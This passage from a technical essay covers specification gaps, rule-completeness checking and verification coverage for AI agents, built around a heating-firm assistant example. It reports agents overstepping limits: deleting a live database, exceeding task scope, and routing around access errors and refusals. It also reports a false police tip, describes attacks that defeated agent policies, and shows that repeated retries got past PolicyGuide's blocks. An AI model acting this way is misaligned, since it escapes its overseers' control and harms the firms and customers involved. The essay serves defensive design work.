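At first the incomplete goal works very well, and a manager judging it then would be pleased. True value starts to fall only after the idle hours run out, while the proxy score keeps rising. If the firm requires at least two hours of checking, the assistant stops at a true value of 16, which is still much better than at the start. If the minimum is six minutes, the firm ends up worse off than if the assistant had never optimized anything.

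Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result concerns this difference. For any chosen level of utility, optimizing the proxy will leave utility below that level if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. For this to hold, the true utility and the constraint must together ensure, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The example qualifies because the ten-hour limit caps both attributes and the product falls toward zero as either one disappears.

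Even a crude rule, such as "check every quotation over 1,000 dollars", may give a firm a lot of protection, because it can act as a minimum. Without a rule, the minimum is whatever the agent's tools and permissions physically allow. The theorem also indicates that the most worrying omissions are those where ignoring the omitted thing helps the agent with its task. Checking takes time that the assistant could spend answering, so there is constant pressure to check less. Lying to the building inspectorate doesn't improve the assistant's score, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The false police tip probably involved an omission of this less predictable kind.

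Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to keep the attributes the proxy leaves out roughly unchanged, which side-effect penalties are meant to do. The other is to have a person revise the proxy repeatedly while the robot works.

A specification can mention an attribute and still be unsafe, because the designer can give that attribute the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy reward is correct except that it also rewards reaching an intermediate step, at one-twentieth of the reward for the real goal. After each success the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it earns more by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a firm that paid its assistant a little for each repair visit it scheduled, and much more for each finished repair, could end up with many scheduled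 visits and few finished repairs.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Adding a rule for each harmful action as it turns up may not help much if the agent keeps looking for alternatives. Suppose the firm tells its assistant to reduce the total of overdue invoices, and the assistant deletes them. The manager forbids deleting invoices, so the assistant marks them as paid. The manager forbids that too, so it moves the due dates to 2090. Each ban removes the agent's top-ranked action, and the next one is likely to be similar and do the same harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If he is right, a capable agent will find the few action types missing from a nearly complete list of bans.

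One reply is that this assumes strong optimization, in which an agent searches widely through possible actions and ranks them by a fixed goal. An agent built on a language model often acts more like a person would in the same situation. If it finds it cannot delete invoices, it may just report this and stop.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, give some evidence on how often agents stop when they are blocked. In one test, a model working on an office task had just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 percent of runs, and Astra in 19 percent. In another test, a second model had refused the agent's request and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never did. OpenAI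 notes that the barrier test mostly involved low stakes and that it ran the models without its usual system-level controls.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore describes some real agents quite well, even though they are not ideal optimizers. The tendency varies a great deal by model and by type of barrier, and an explicit refusal with a reason seems to work far better than a bare error message. Rules about effects probably leave the agent fewer alternatives. For example, the rule "Only a payment may reduce what a customer owes" forbids both deleting the invoice and marking it as paid, and a companion rule on due dates would forbid moving the due date to 2090.

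### Instructions that leave out the target

Many harmful actions by coding agents are familiar operations applied to the wrong target. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provided software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The instruction had not restricted the agent to the staging environment.

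Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, from incidents and documented tool behavior of this kind. One group of its tasks draws on the deletion of a production database at the code-hosting company GitLab in 2017, which happened long before anyone used AI agents for such work. The benchmark has 69 families of tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. In each family, the environment and the one correct action stay the same while the wording of the instruction changes along three axes:

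| Axis | Levels | What becomes less clear or more serious | Matching attribute in access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent clarity | 4 | Which operation the user wants | Action |
| Target certainty | 4 | Which object the user means | Object |
| Blast radius | 2 | Whether a mistake would spread to shared or live systems | Environment |

The matching attributes come from an access control model by NIST, the US standards institute. In that model, a system decides whether to allow a request based on who is asking, what they want to do, which object they want to do it to, and the environment. The researchers kept "who" fixed and varied the other three. The levels of those three attributes give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total.

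The experiment tested five combinations of a model and a coding agent in isolated containers, with confirmation prompts turned off. A program compared the state of the environment before and after each run and recorded whether the agent had done the right thing, changed the wrong object, or gone further than necessary.

The agent crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs", but the body and results table show that it covers only runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, overstepped in 27.0 percent of all runs and succeeded safely in 21.4 percent, so it acted in 48.4 percent, and 27.0 ÷ 48.4 is 55.8 percent.

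Unclear targets lowered the rate of safe successes the most. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When several objects fitted the description, the rate fell to 8.6 percent, because the agents picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. Vague wording about the operation lowered the rate less, from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

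Cues about severity had almost no effect on whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the task concerned a contained system and 64.0 percent when it concerned a shared or live one. Severity had only two levels, which makes this a weaker test than the others, but the difference was small for all five combinations. The models were also fairly small or old by late-2026 standards. Even so, the result is a reason not to let an agent judge consequences by default. Whoever writes the specification should decide which systems need extra care and enforce that outside the model.

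Most of these failures are scope errors. The user wanted a branch deleted, but not that one, so adding action types to the specification would not have helped. Some failures may be rule violations, since agents sometimes exceeded the instruction even when it named the target exactly.

The rate of overreach also varied widely with the kind of system. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4 to 37.6 percent of runs on tasks that change one bounded object, such as an issue or a build file. On tasks that work through shared controls, they did so in 59.8 percent of runs for deployment and traffic and 77.2 percent for infrastructure and monitoring. Changing an alert rule to silence one alarm can easily silence others, even if the agent has identified the right alarm.

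The agents asked more questions when the target was less certain, but not when the possible damage was greater. Uncertainty about the target presumably led to more questions because "which of these three branches?" is easy to formulate. How often a model asked also depended on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8 percent of runs inside OpenAI's Codex agent but only 10.5 percent inside OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it. The heating firm's assistant has five tools, and none of them lets it ask the manager a question.

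## Checking a rule set for cases it leaves out

Suppose the heating firm's manager has listed the consequential effects and written rules for them. The rules depend on conditions, such as whether an action destroys data or reaches someone outside the firm. A program can check whether the rules leave out any combination of those conditions. Engineers have used this method for decades, and it has found omissions that expert reviewers missed. But it cannot find a condition that nobody thought to include.

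### The completeness check

Each rule pairs a condition with a verdict. A set of rules with conditions g₁ to gₙ is complete if at least one of the conditions holds for every possible action:

g₁ or g₂ or … or gₙ is always true

The set is consistent if no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same action. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on a large real-world specification, explains that both checks reduce to determining whether long logical expressions are always true.

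For a small example, suppose the manager sorts actions by whether they are destructive and whether they are external, meaning that they affect someone outside the firm. There are three rules:

| | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Forbid | Ask |
| Not destructive | (no rule) | Allow |

Anyone can spot the gap in a table this small. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, finds it by looking for an action that makes every rule's condition false:

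1. One of the two rules in the top row applies to any destructive action, so the missing case must be non-destructive.
2. The "allow" rule applies to any non-destructive action that is internal, so the missing case must also be external.
3. No rule applies to an action that is external but not destructive, so the solver returns this combination as the missing case.

Most web forms belong in that cell, and so did the false police tip.

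Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Twenty conditions give about a million, and 60 give more than 10¹⁸. Solvers can usually avoid checking each combination by ruling out large groups at once, as in step 1, but no known method is fast in every case.

Many solvers can also handle rules with numbers, which often leave gaps at the boundaries. If the assistant must ask before sending a quotation over 1,000 dollars and may send one under 1,000 dollars without asking, the solver returns a quotation of exactly 1,000 dollars as a case neither rule covers.

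The consistency check works similarly. The firm forbids emailing customer data to anyone outside the firm. If the manager adds a rule that the assistant may send customers a copy of their own service record, both rules apply whenever a customer asks for one. The solver can find the overlap, but a person has to decide which rule should take priority.

### Conditions missing from the vocabulary

Now suppose the manager fills the empty cell with "allow", thinking of price inquiries and booking forms. The rules are complete, and the solver finds nothing wrong. But one could also ask whether an action involves impersonating a witness. This third condition splits each of the four cells in two:

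| | Not impersonating a witness | Impersonating a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive, external | Forbid | Forbid |
| Destructive, internal | Ask | Ask |
| Not destructive, external | Allow | Allow |
| Not destructive, internal | Allow | Allow |

All eight cells have a verdict, so the check still passes, and the assistant may send the police a false sighting. The check misses any condition that the rules do not mention. If "g₁ or … or gₙ" is true for every combination of the old conditions, it stays true whatever value a new condition takes. Passing the check therefore shows that the rules cover every combination of the conditions they mention, but gives no evidence that they mention enough conditions.

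The manager was thinking of booking forms, so the verdict on false witness statements was not deliberate. The solver still counts that case as covered. It does not check whether a verdict is sensible, so "forbid" or "ask" would also have counted.

The check becomes useful again once somebody has thought of the new condition. If the manager narrows the permission to external actions that do not impersonate anyone, the solver returns the impersonation case as a gap. With dozens of rules, this could save a lot of rereading.

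A condition can also be in the vocabulary but have the wrong meaning. If the software that classifies actions treats only deletion as destructive, the rules allow the assistant to blank a customer's record. The solver cannot find this scope error because it takes the classification as given.

### Results from aircraft requirements

*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) reports that a program named DETRAN could already check decision tables for gaps and overlaps by 1968. In 1991, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues published a broader set of completeness criteria for software that controls physical processes. Their criteria call for requirements to specify a response to every possible input, and also what happens when an expected input does not arrive. Rules for agents often omit the second part. For example, if an assistant must ask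 a manager before deleting a record, and the manager is on holiday, the firm needs a rule about how long the assistant waits and what it does then.

In the mid-1990s, Heimdahl and Leveson applied an automated check to the requirements for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the check covered large portions of the specification and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

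Heitmeyer's own team, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tested the flight software requirements for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. Engineers had written these in a tabular notation called SCR (Software Cost Reduction). A condition table in this notation gives the value of an output for each operating mode and condition. The tool checked 36 of these tables, with 98 rows in total, and reported 19 errors. Seventeen were real, and every one was a missing case:

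| Missing cases | Cause |
|---|---|
| 9 | The tables gave no behavior for the third value of one variable |
| 4 | Some tables omitted submodes of one operating mode |
| 3 | A revision increased the number of steering phases from three to four, and nobody updated these tables |
| 1 | Two conditions, partly about distance to the target, did not cover every possibility |

A team of computer scientists from the laboratory, including one of the paper's authors, and a team of engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the A-7 document carefully. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain why reviewers are more likely to miss gaps than overlaps. A reader can find an overlap from the table alone, but to find a gap, the reader must also know every value a variable can take, and the A-7 document gave those values elsewhere or not at all.

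The steering phases are the closest parallel to an agent whose tools change. The tables were presumably complete when first written, and became incomplete when someone added a phase. A firm could avoid this by keeping one list of the possible values for each condition, such as every kind of place the assistant can send data, and rerunning the check whenever the list changes. This should take very little computing time, since all the checks on the A-7 tables took 245 seconds on a 1990s workstation.

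The tool also found 57 overlaps between rows in three much larger tables, which describe how the aircraft's software switches between modes. In one, if the Doppler radar came on at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and certain other conditions held, the software could switch to either of two navigation modes. The researchers think a few of the 57 were not errors, because the events that would trigger them may be impossible.

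False alarms of this sort are common. A simple tool may treat "x − y is over 1,200" and "x is under 1,200 + y" as unrelated yes-or-no conditions, and then warn about what happens when both are true, though they never can be. If most warnings are like this, people will have trouble finding the real ones. The usual remedy is to tell the solver which combinations are impossible, but a wrong assumption hides real gaps. For example, the heating firm's manager might tell it that only send_email and submit_form can reach outsiders, forgetting that run_command can too.

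### The same check on an agent's plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) runs a completeness check on plans that an agent writes before it acts. A plan consists of steps joined by branches, and each branch has a condition, or guard. At every step, an automated verifier called Dafny checks that at least one guard must be true, given what the agent can know by then. If none were true, the agent could get stuck halfway, perhaps after canceling a customer's flight but before booking the replacement.

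One of their examples shows how a complete plan can still be wrong. An airline lets customers cancel only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first confirm that no flight in the reservation has been flown. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if there are 24 or fewer and refuses otherwise. Those two branches cover every number of hours, so the plan passes the completeness check even though it never checks whether the customer has flown.

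He and colleagues catch this error with a separate check that compares the plan with formal versions of the airline's rules. The check works only because someone had written a rule about flown flights. Their system also blocks any tool call that would break a formal rule. On 207 tasks with four models, it recorded no violations, while no other system they tested got above 93 percent compliance. But the score measures only compliance with the rules that were written. If the airline had forgotten the rule on flown flights, the agent could have refunded trips that people had already taken without breaking any rule.

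### Actions that no rule mentions

A rule set with gaps needs a default rule, and some notations have one built in. In SCR, an event table lists only the events that change an output, and any other event leaves the output unchanged. This makes the table complete by definition, so Heitmeyer and colleagues did not check event tables for missing cases. Their tool therefore could not detect when an engineer had left out an event that should change the output. Policy languages for agents also have built-in defaults, but the default varies between languages.

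Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language in which unmentioned actions go ahead. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions to check and a response. This one makes the agent ask before it sends money to anyone outside the user's family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

If an action triggers no rule, such as changing the account's password, nothing stops the agent from taking it. A single rule can still block everything it doesn't explicitly allow within the kind of action it covers. In the team's tests with a household robot, one rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This protects laptops and any object the rule's author never considered. But the rule only applies to pouring, so the robot could still drop a laptop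 into a full sink unless another rule stops it.

The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories for the robot and detected over 90 percent of the risky programs a coding agent wrote. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from the test set's own risk descriptions, so the coding result covers only known dangers. They also had OpenAI's o1, a language model, generate rules for the robot, and these identified only about 71 percent of the risky cases, even though o1 had worked examples to follow.

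A firm that wants the opposite default could probably get it in this language with one more rule:

```
rule @ask_if_unreviewed
trigger before_action
check !is_reviewed_action
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Someone would have to write `is_reviewed_action`, a small program that compares the action with the firm's inventory. How useful the rule is would depend on how well the program works.

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that refuses any tool call that does not fit its policy. Before each task, a language model turns the user's request into this policy, which describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. For "pay my Acme invoice", the agent may read the invoices and then pay Acme an amount that appears in them. It cannot send email, because the policy contains no email step.

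But the refusal does not extend to arguments. If a policy permits a tool but does not mention one of its arguments, the agent can give that argument any value. One generated policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who would receive it, so a hijacked agent could have redirected the money. In another, the model got an argument's name wrong, which left the real argument unrestricted. The researchers point out that comparing the policy with the tool's list of arguments would catch this second mistake.

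They tested the policies by assuming an attacker already controlled the agent, then checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, the policies blocked 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks on short tasks. On longer tasks, where attackers misused tools the agent needed, the policies blocked 65 percent of 212 attacks, compared with 32 percent for a plain list of permitted tools.

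More than four-fifths of the successful attacks depended on meaning, usually the meaning of text the agent wrote. One attacker, for instance, wanted to turn a job candidate's rejection into a "strong hire" in an interview summary. The agent had to write that file, so no rule about tools or file names could separate the honest version from the false one. Similarly, no rule about form submissions could have distinguished the police tip from a form containing true statements.

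Agents with policies that refuse by default completed between one and five fewer of the 97 short tasks than agents with no policy. Some policies were too literal, such as one that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". The agents often failed to recover from a refusal, and 11 of the 20 short-task runs that had one ended in failure. This loss seems acceptable for an agent that handles money, but perhaps not for one that only sorts photographs.

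| Language | A tool that no rule mentions | An argument that no rule mentions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The agent may use it | The agent may give it any value |
| Sapien | The system refuses the call | The agent may give it any value |
| Cedar | The system refuses the call | The agent may give it any value, if a rule permits the call |

### Automated analysis of Cedar policies

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, whose AgentCore service can use it to check agents' tool calls. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something always overrides one that permits it. Its designers kept the language simple enough for software to translate policies into logical formulas that a solver can analyze.

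The analysis can find a rule that never applies, such as one permitting refunds that are over 500 dollars and under 100. It can also find a condition that is always true, such as "the refund is under 500 dollars or over 100", which would permit refunds of any size. The author probably meant "and". It can flag very broad permissions, such as a rule that lets an agent use every tool without conditions. It can also compare two versions of a policy and return a request that only the new one permits. These checks are especially valuable when a language model has drafted the rules from a manager's description.

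An ordinary completeness check would be useless here, because Cedar either allows or denies every request. Even an empty policy is complete, since it denies everything. The solver therefore cannot distinguish an action the firm decided to refuse from one nobody considered. Conflicts between rules don't show up either, because a prohibition always overrides a permission.

A firm could recover some of this information by writing an explicit prohibition for everything it has decided to refuse. A solver could then search for requests that no rule permits or forbids. The manager could review these cases, which the firm has not deliberately decided.

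The analysis is also limited to the information in each request. If a request to submit a form includes the web address and the text, a Cedar rule can restrict the address. The rule could forbid false statements only if another program had already checked the text and added the result to the request. Cedar also has no information about what a tool does, so a rule that permits run_command for "maintenance" appears narrow in a solver's analysis, even though the tool can have many different effects.

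### An entry for every tool that changes something

Another way to find missing rules is to compare the rule set with a separate list, such as the list of tools. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, do this for customer-service agents. Their system has a language model turn a company's written policy into a flowchart of permitted procedures. A second set of instructions then makes the model review the result:

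1. It goes through the policy line by line and checks that some step in the flowchart enforces each requirement.
2. Where the policy lists possible causes of a problem, it names the step that deals with each cause.
3. It checks that every tool that changes data has an authorization step, with all the policy's conditions before it and a check of the result after it.
4. It looks for steps that an agent could never satisfy, because these would block legitimate requests.

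An ordinary program also checks the tools, so the comparison does not depend entirely on the model. The researchers ran this program on flowcharts for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It flagged one tool, the phone company's disable_roaming, which had no authorization step anywhere.

Kang and colleagues found that the policy told the agent when to enable roaming but never authorized disabling it. They concluded that the flowchart correctly omitted the tool, which is fair because the flowchart is meant to represent the policy faithfully. But the policy itself also seems to be missing a rule. A customer back from a trip might want roaming turned off, and nothing suggests that the company ever decided whether an agent may do it. The comparison revealed this gap with very little effort, but only someone at the company could say whether the agent should be allowed to disable roaming.

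He and colleagues use a similar method by hand. They go through the policy clause by clause and make sure that every rule about changing data has a formal version if a program can enforce it from the record of tool calls. This catches rules missing from the formal version, but not rules missing from the policy itself. Comparing the rules with the tool list can catch those, because the list does not come from the policy.

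This check still works only at the level of whole tools, so a single rule about placing orders would satisfy it for submit_form. Comparing the rules with the effects in the inventory would be more thorough.

The entries also need enforcement. PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorized change after each message from the user and tells the agent what to do instead, but then lets further attempts through until the next message. The researchers chose this design so that agents could recover from a mistaken block, but it also means that an agent could get past a correct block by trying again. When they forced an agent to retry blocked changes ten times in each of 13 saved conversations, all 130 retries went through.

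Finally, some consequential actions do not involve a tool. Kang and colleagues prove that a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the checker runs before every point where the agent could first go wrong. A checker that runs only when the agent calls a data-changing tool misses whatever the agent says. The phone company's technical support agent often changes nothing itself but tells customers which settings to change on their phones. If the heating firm put its assistant in a chat window, the assistant could tell a customer to relight a boiler that smells of gas, and a list of tools would not include that action.

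## Measuring how much of a system its formal properties constrain

A table of rules gives a verdict for each kind of action, but some requirements are about the order of events, such as "the assistant sends nothing before a manager confirms it". Engineers write such a requirement as a property, a statement in formal logic that every run of a system must satisfy. Software can sometimes prove that a system satisfies all its properties, but the system may still misbehave in a way that none of them rules out. Katz, Grumberg and Geist (1999) address this problem in *Have I Written Enough Properties?* They explain that engineers usually looked for missing properties by reviewing the existing ones by hand, which becomes impractical when there are many.

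### Model checking and mutation coverage

Model checking works on a simplified description of a system, called a model (unrelated to language models), which lists the system's possible states and the transitions between them. The checker examines every reachable state. If some run breaks a property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample, which helps engineers find the fault. Otherwise, most tools just report success. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi argue that engineers should be suspicious even of a successful result, because the model may contain a mistake or the list of properties may be incomplete.

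Mutation coverage tests the list of properties by deliberately breaking the model:

1. The checker confirms that the model satisfies every property.
2. A program changes one element of the model, for example by removing a transition.
3. The checker tests the properties again. If at least one now fails, the element is covered. If they all still hold, the system could get that element wrong and still pass.
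4. The program undoes the change and moves on to the next element.

coverage = covered elements ÷ all elements

Coverage here means the fraction of a model's elements that its formal properties constrain. It differs from the coverage of action types because a program can count the elements in the model. It also differs from the coverage that software testers usually measure, which is the share of the code that their tests run. A similar measure would not help here, because a model checker visits every reachable state whether or not any property depends on it.

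### A four-step email workflow

Suppose the heating firm's assistant sends quotations in four steps. It drafts an email, a manager confirms it, the assistant sends it, and the assistant logs what it sent. The firm has written one property, that the assistant sends nothing before a manager confirms it. The model satisfies this property. The mutations skip one step at a time and let the workflow carry on:

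| Skipped step | What happens | Does the property still hold? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The manager confirms a blank email and the assistant sends it | Yes | No |
| Confirm | The assistant sends an email that nobody has confirmed | No | Yes |
| Send | The assistant logs an email it never sent | Yes | No |
| Log | The assistant sends the email and keeps no record | Yes | No |

Coverage is 1/4. No property constrains logging, so if someone rewrote the workflow and forgot the log, the new version would still pass. The firm might not discover the missing log until a customer disputed a price. The gap at the drafting step matters less because a manager would probably notice a blank email.

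Adding the property "after sending an email, the assistant logs it" raises coverage to 2/4. The firm could reach 4/4 by also specifying that the assistant sends every confirmed email and that nobody confirms an email before the assistant has drafted it.

But this score depends on the choice of mutations. If each mutation repeats a step instead of skipping it, the same four properties give a coverage of 0/4, because none of them limits how often a step can happen. Drafting or logging twice is harmless, but sending a quotation twice is a nuisance, and in a similar workflow for payments the same gap could be expensive. A coverage figure therefore means little without a list of the mutations used.

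### Which changes to make

*Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (Hoskote, Kam and colleagues, 1999) proposed the metric that most later work builds on. A state is covered for a signal, which is a yes-or-no variable such as "confirmed", if flipping the signal's value in that state alone makes a property fail. Coverage is the share of states covered for at least one signal.

To save computing time, their algorithm uses a slightly different definition and accepts only a restricted kind of property. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi found some of its results odd. For example, it can count states as covered by a property that is true of every possible system and so constrains nothing.

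They suggest a second kind of mutation, which fixes a signal at "true" or "false" throughout the design. If the firm could fix "logged" at "false" everywhere without breaking a property, the specification would not require anything to be logged. They also argue against mutating inputs, because the system does not control them. For the assistant, inputs include what customers write and what websites return.

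Another choice is whether to make a change every time the system visits a state or only once. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues prove in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* that a property can fail under either kind of change and still hold under the other. The property "the assistant logs an email at some point" fails if the assistant never logs anything, but still holds if one entry among hundreds is missing. The property "the assistant logs either every email or none" fails if one entry is missing, but still holds if the assistant never logs anything. The firm would want to try both kinds of change, since a log with a few missing entries can mislead people more than no log.

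An element can also be uncovered because it has a backup. If the assistant logs every email in two places and the property requires a record in at least one, the firm can remove either log without breaking the property. Both logs then look unnecessary, and someone who deleted everything uncovered would delete both. To deal with this, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility:

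responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other elements that have to change before the property depends on this one. Each of the two logs has a responsibility of 1/2, because changing one makes the other essential. With a hundred logs, each would have a responsibility of 1/100, which suggests the firm is keeping more copies than it needs. Elements that no property depends on under any circumstances have a responsibility of 0, and they are the place to look for missing properties.

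The simplest way to calculate coverage is to rerun the checker after every change to the model, so the time grows with the square of the number of states. Many of the changed models are nearly identical, and Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi describe an algorithm that shares work between them. Its average time grows with n log n, where n is the number of states. For a million states, that is roughly 20 million units of work instead of a trillion.

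### Finding the missing property

A coverage score shows where a property may be missing, but someone still has to work out what the property should be. Katz and colleagues build the most permissive system that the properties allow and compare it with the real one. If the permissive system can do something the real one cannot, either a property is missing or the engineers forgot to build something.

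They tried this on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two competing requests to grant. In one test, they altered the circuit and dropped the requirement that it never grant both requests at once. The altered circuit satisfied the remaining properties, but the comparison returned a state with both grants active, which pointed directly to the missing requirement.

The properties pass this comparison completely only if they describe everything the system does. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi consider this too strict, because a specification should be much more abstract than the system. Their objection seems even stronger for an AI assistant, since nobody wants a specification that settles the wording of every email. Full coverage is therefore not a sensible target in itself. Each gap in coverage is a place to check, and for many gaps the right decision is to leave the agent free.

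Goldberg (2020), in *Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties*, has a program propose the missing properties. If F is a formula describing a circuit and P₁ to Pₖ are its properties, the program looks for a statement Q such that

F implies Q, but (P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₖ) does not imply Q

Q is therefore true of the circuit, but the specification does not require it. A person then decides whether Q is desirable. If it is, the specification needs another property, and if not, the circuit has a bug.

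The email workflow with its single property has examples of both. "After sending an email, the assistant logs it" is true of the workflow, and the firm would want to add it as a property. "The manager never refuses a draft" is also true, because the workflow has no step for refusing, and the firm should add one.

Goldberg's program repeats the search for each piece of the formula, so that every part of the design has a generated property that tests it. Generating a property that covers only the response to a single input takes time roughly proportional to the size of the formula, while generating a more general one can take exponentially longer.

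This method cannot generate a property that the system violates, because every statement it generates is true of the system as built. For example, if the workflow wrongly lets the assistant send quotations to any address, the program will never generate the property "quotations go only to customers". Goldberg leaves such bugs to a companion method, which generates statements that are false of the system and uses them to look for tests that expose incorrect behavior.

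Language models can also draft missing properties. In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026) tested this at the chipmaker Infineon, using agents that read a coverage report, found the uncovered parts of a chip design and wrote properties for them. Coverage rose by 3 to 33 percentage points across all 15 combinations of five designs and three language models. The highest coverage was 92 percent, which GPT-5 achieved on a design where it had reached 70 percent without the extra agents.

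The share of properties that the tool could prove fell in six of the 15 combinations. An unproved property may be a mistake by the language model or a sign of a real bug, so engineers still have to examine it. Engineers also have to examine the proved properties, because an agent that writes a property by reading the code may restate what the code does, including its errors. The Infineon agents could also consult the design's specification, which should reduce this problem, but a rise in coverage cannot show whether it did.

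### Properties that hold only because nothing happens

When the mutation skipped the "send" step, the firm's property held because the assistant never sent anything. Engineers call this vacuity. The standard example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in a system where nobody can make a request.

Suppose the firm adds the property "if the manager refuses a draft, the assistant does not send it", but the workflow has no step for refusing. The property holds only because its condition never arises. The checker still reports success, and the firm may conclude that the assistant handles refusals safely.

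One common way to detect a vacuous property is to have the checker try to prove that the manager never refuses a draft. If it can, the property is vacuous. If it can't, its counterexample is a run containing a refusal, which an engineer can read to see how the property applies.

The other method is to change the property instead of the system. The engineer replaces "the assistant does not send it" with something impossible, such as "1 equals 2", and runs the check again. If the property still holds, the original clause had no effect on the result. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi therefore describe vacuity as a kind of coverage metric for the specification.

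Vacuity often comes from assumptions that are too strict. If engineers rule out too many inputs, the checker never reaches the cases they wanted to test, and the proof becomes easier because those cases are excluded.

### Bounded model checking in practice

*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, November 2026) examines how programmers use bounded model checking, which works directly on a program's code and usually limits how many times each loop can repeat. A programmer writes a harness, a short piece of code that calls one function with arbitrary inputs, states any assumptions about them, and asserts what should be true afterwards.

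The researchers found 457 eligible projects in public code repositories and chose 24, favoring popular and mature ones. The 24 projects contained 2,005 verification artifacts (harnesses and their settings). Half the harnesses had seven lines of code or fewer. When the researchers ran the artifacts, 97.2 percent finished within the time and memory limits, and none of those runs showed a property to be false.

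The median artifact covered 98 percent of the lines it could reach. This is line coverage, which counts a line if some run reaches it, even if no property depends on what the line does. The researchers warn that high coverage does not show that the properties are adequate. *Verification Coverage* (Castaño, Braberman and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example of how misleading explored code can be. Its program counts to a million and then reaches an assertion that is always false. A checker that runs out of time during the loop has explored most of the program without testing its only assertion.

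Coverage of whole projects was much lower, and larger projects strongly tended to have lower coverage (a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would mean that a larger project always had lower coverage). The projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, but their harnesses reached only between 1 and 264. In the largest project, the harnesses therefore reached at most about 2 percent of the functions. A programmer who saw only the figure for each artifact could easily think the whole project was nearly finished.

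What the projects verified also depended a good deal on the default settings that the tools' developers chose. No project switched off a check that was on by default. Projects using one tool turned on about 53 percent of the optional checks, and projects using the other turned on none.

Kolyakov and colleagues found errors in the properties or assumptions of 35 harnesses, across ten projects. The most common were:

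| Harnesses | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The harness saves the location of some data instead of a copy | It compares the data with itself |
| 8 | A condition selects the wrong inputs | The proof leaves out ordinary cases or mixes up the cases it should separate |
| 5 | The code evaluates operators in the wrong order | The check can accept incorrect results |
| 3 | The harness assigns a value instead of comparing it | It does not make the intended comparison |
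| 3 | Conditions contradict each other or have no effect | The checker never reaches the assertion, or the assertion tests nothing |

Of the 35 harnesses, 34 still passed verification. In one, the programmer wanted to separate two special addresses from the rest, but wrote a condition meaning "the address is not A, or it is not B". Every address satisfies this, since none can be both A and B. This left the proof for ordinary addresses with no inputs, so it passed. Either vacuity test would have exposed this. Mutation would expose the harnesses that compare data with itself, because they would still pass after someone changed the code to corrupt the data.

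The 35 harnesses are only 1.7 percent of the sample, but the true number may be higher. A language model checked most of the harnesses for errors and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged, so the count leaves out any faulty harnesses the model missed.

### Altering an agent's tools, rules and traces

Mutation coverage does not apply directly to the language model that makes an agent's decisions, because nobody has a model of its states that a checker could explore. But ordinary software surrounds the language model. The heating firm can treat the language model as an input that could contain any request, and verify that the software never sends an unconfirmed email. It can then mutate the software, for instance by removing the confirmation check, and see whether a property fails. An agent that writes a formal plan before acting, like the one He and colleagues built, also provides a small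 model to check for each task.

The firm can apply the same idea to the assistant's traces. Suppose a program enforces the firm's four original rules. Someone takes the trace of an ordinary quotation, changes one thing, and runs the program on the result:

| Change to the trace | Does a rule react? |
|---|---|
| The assistant also deletes the customer's record without asking | Yes |
| The assistant also emails the customer list to a supplier | Yes |
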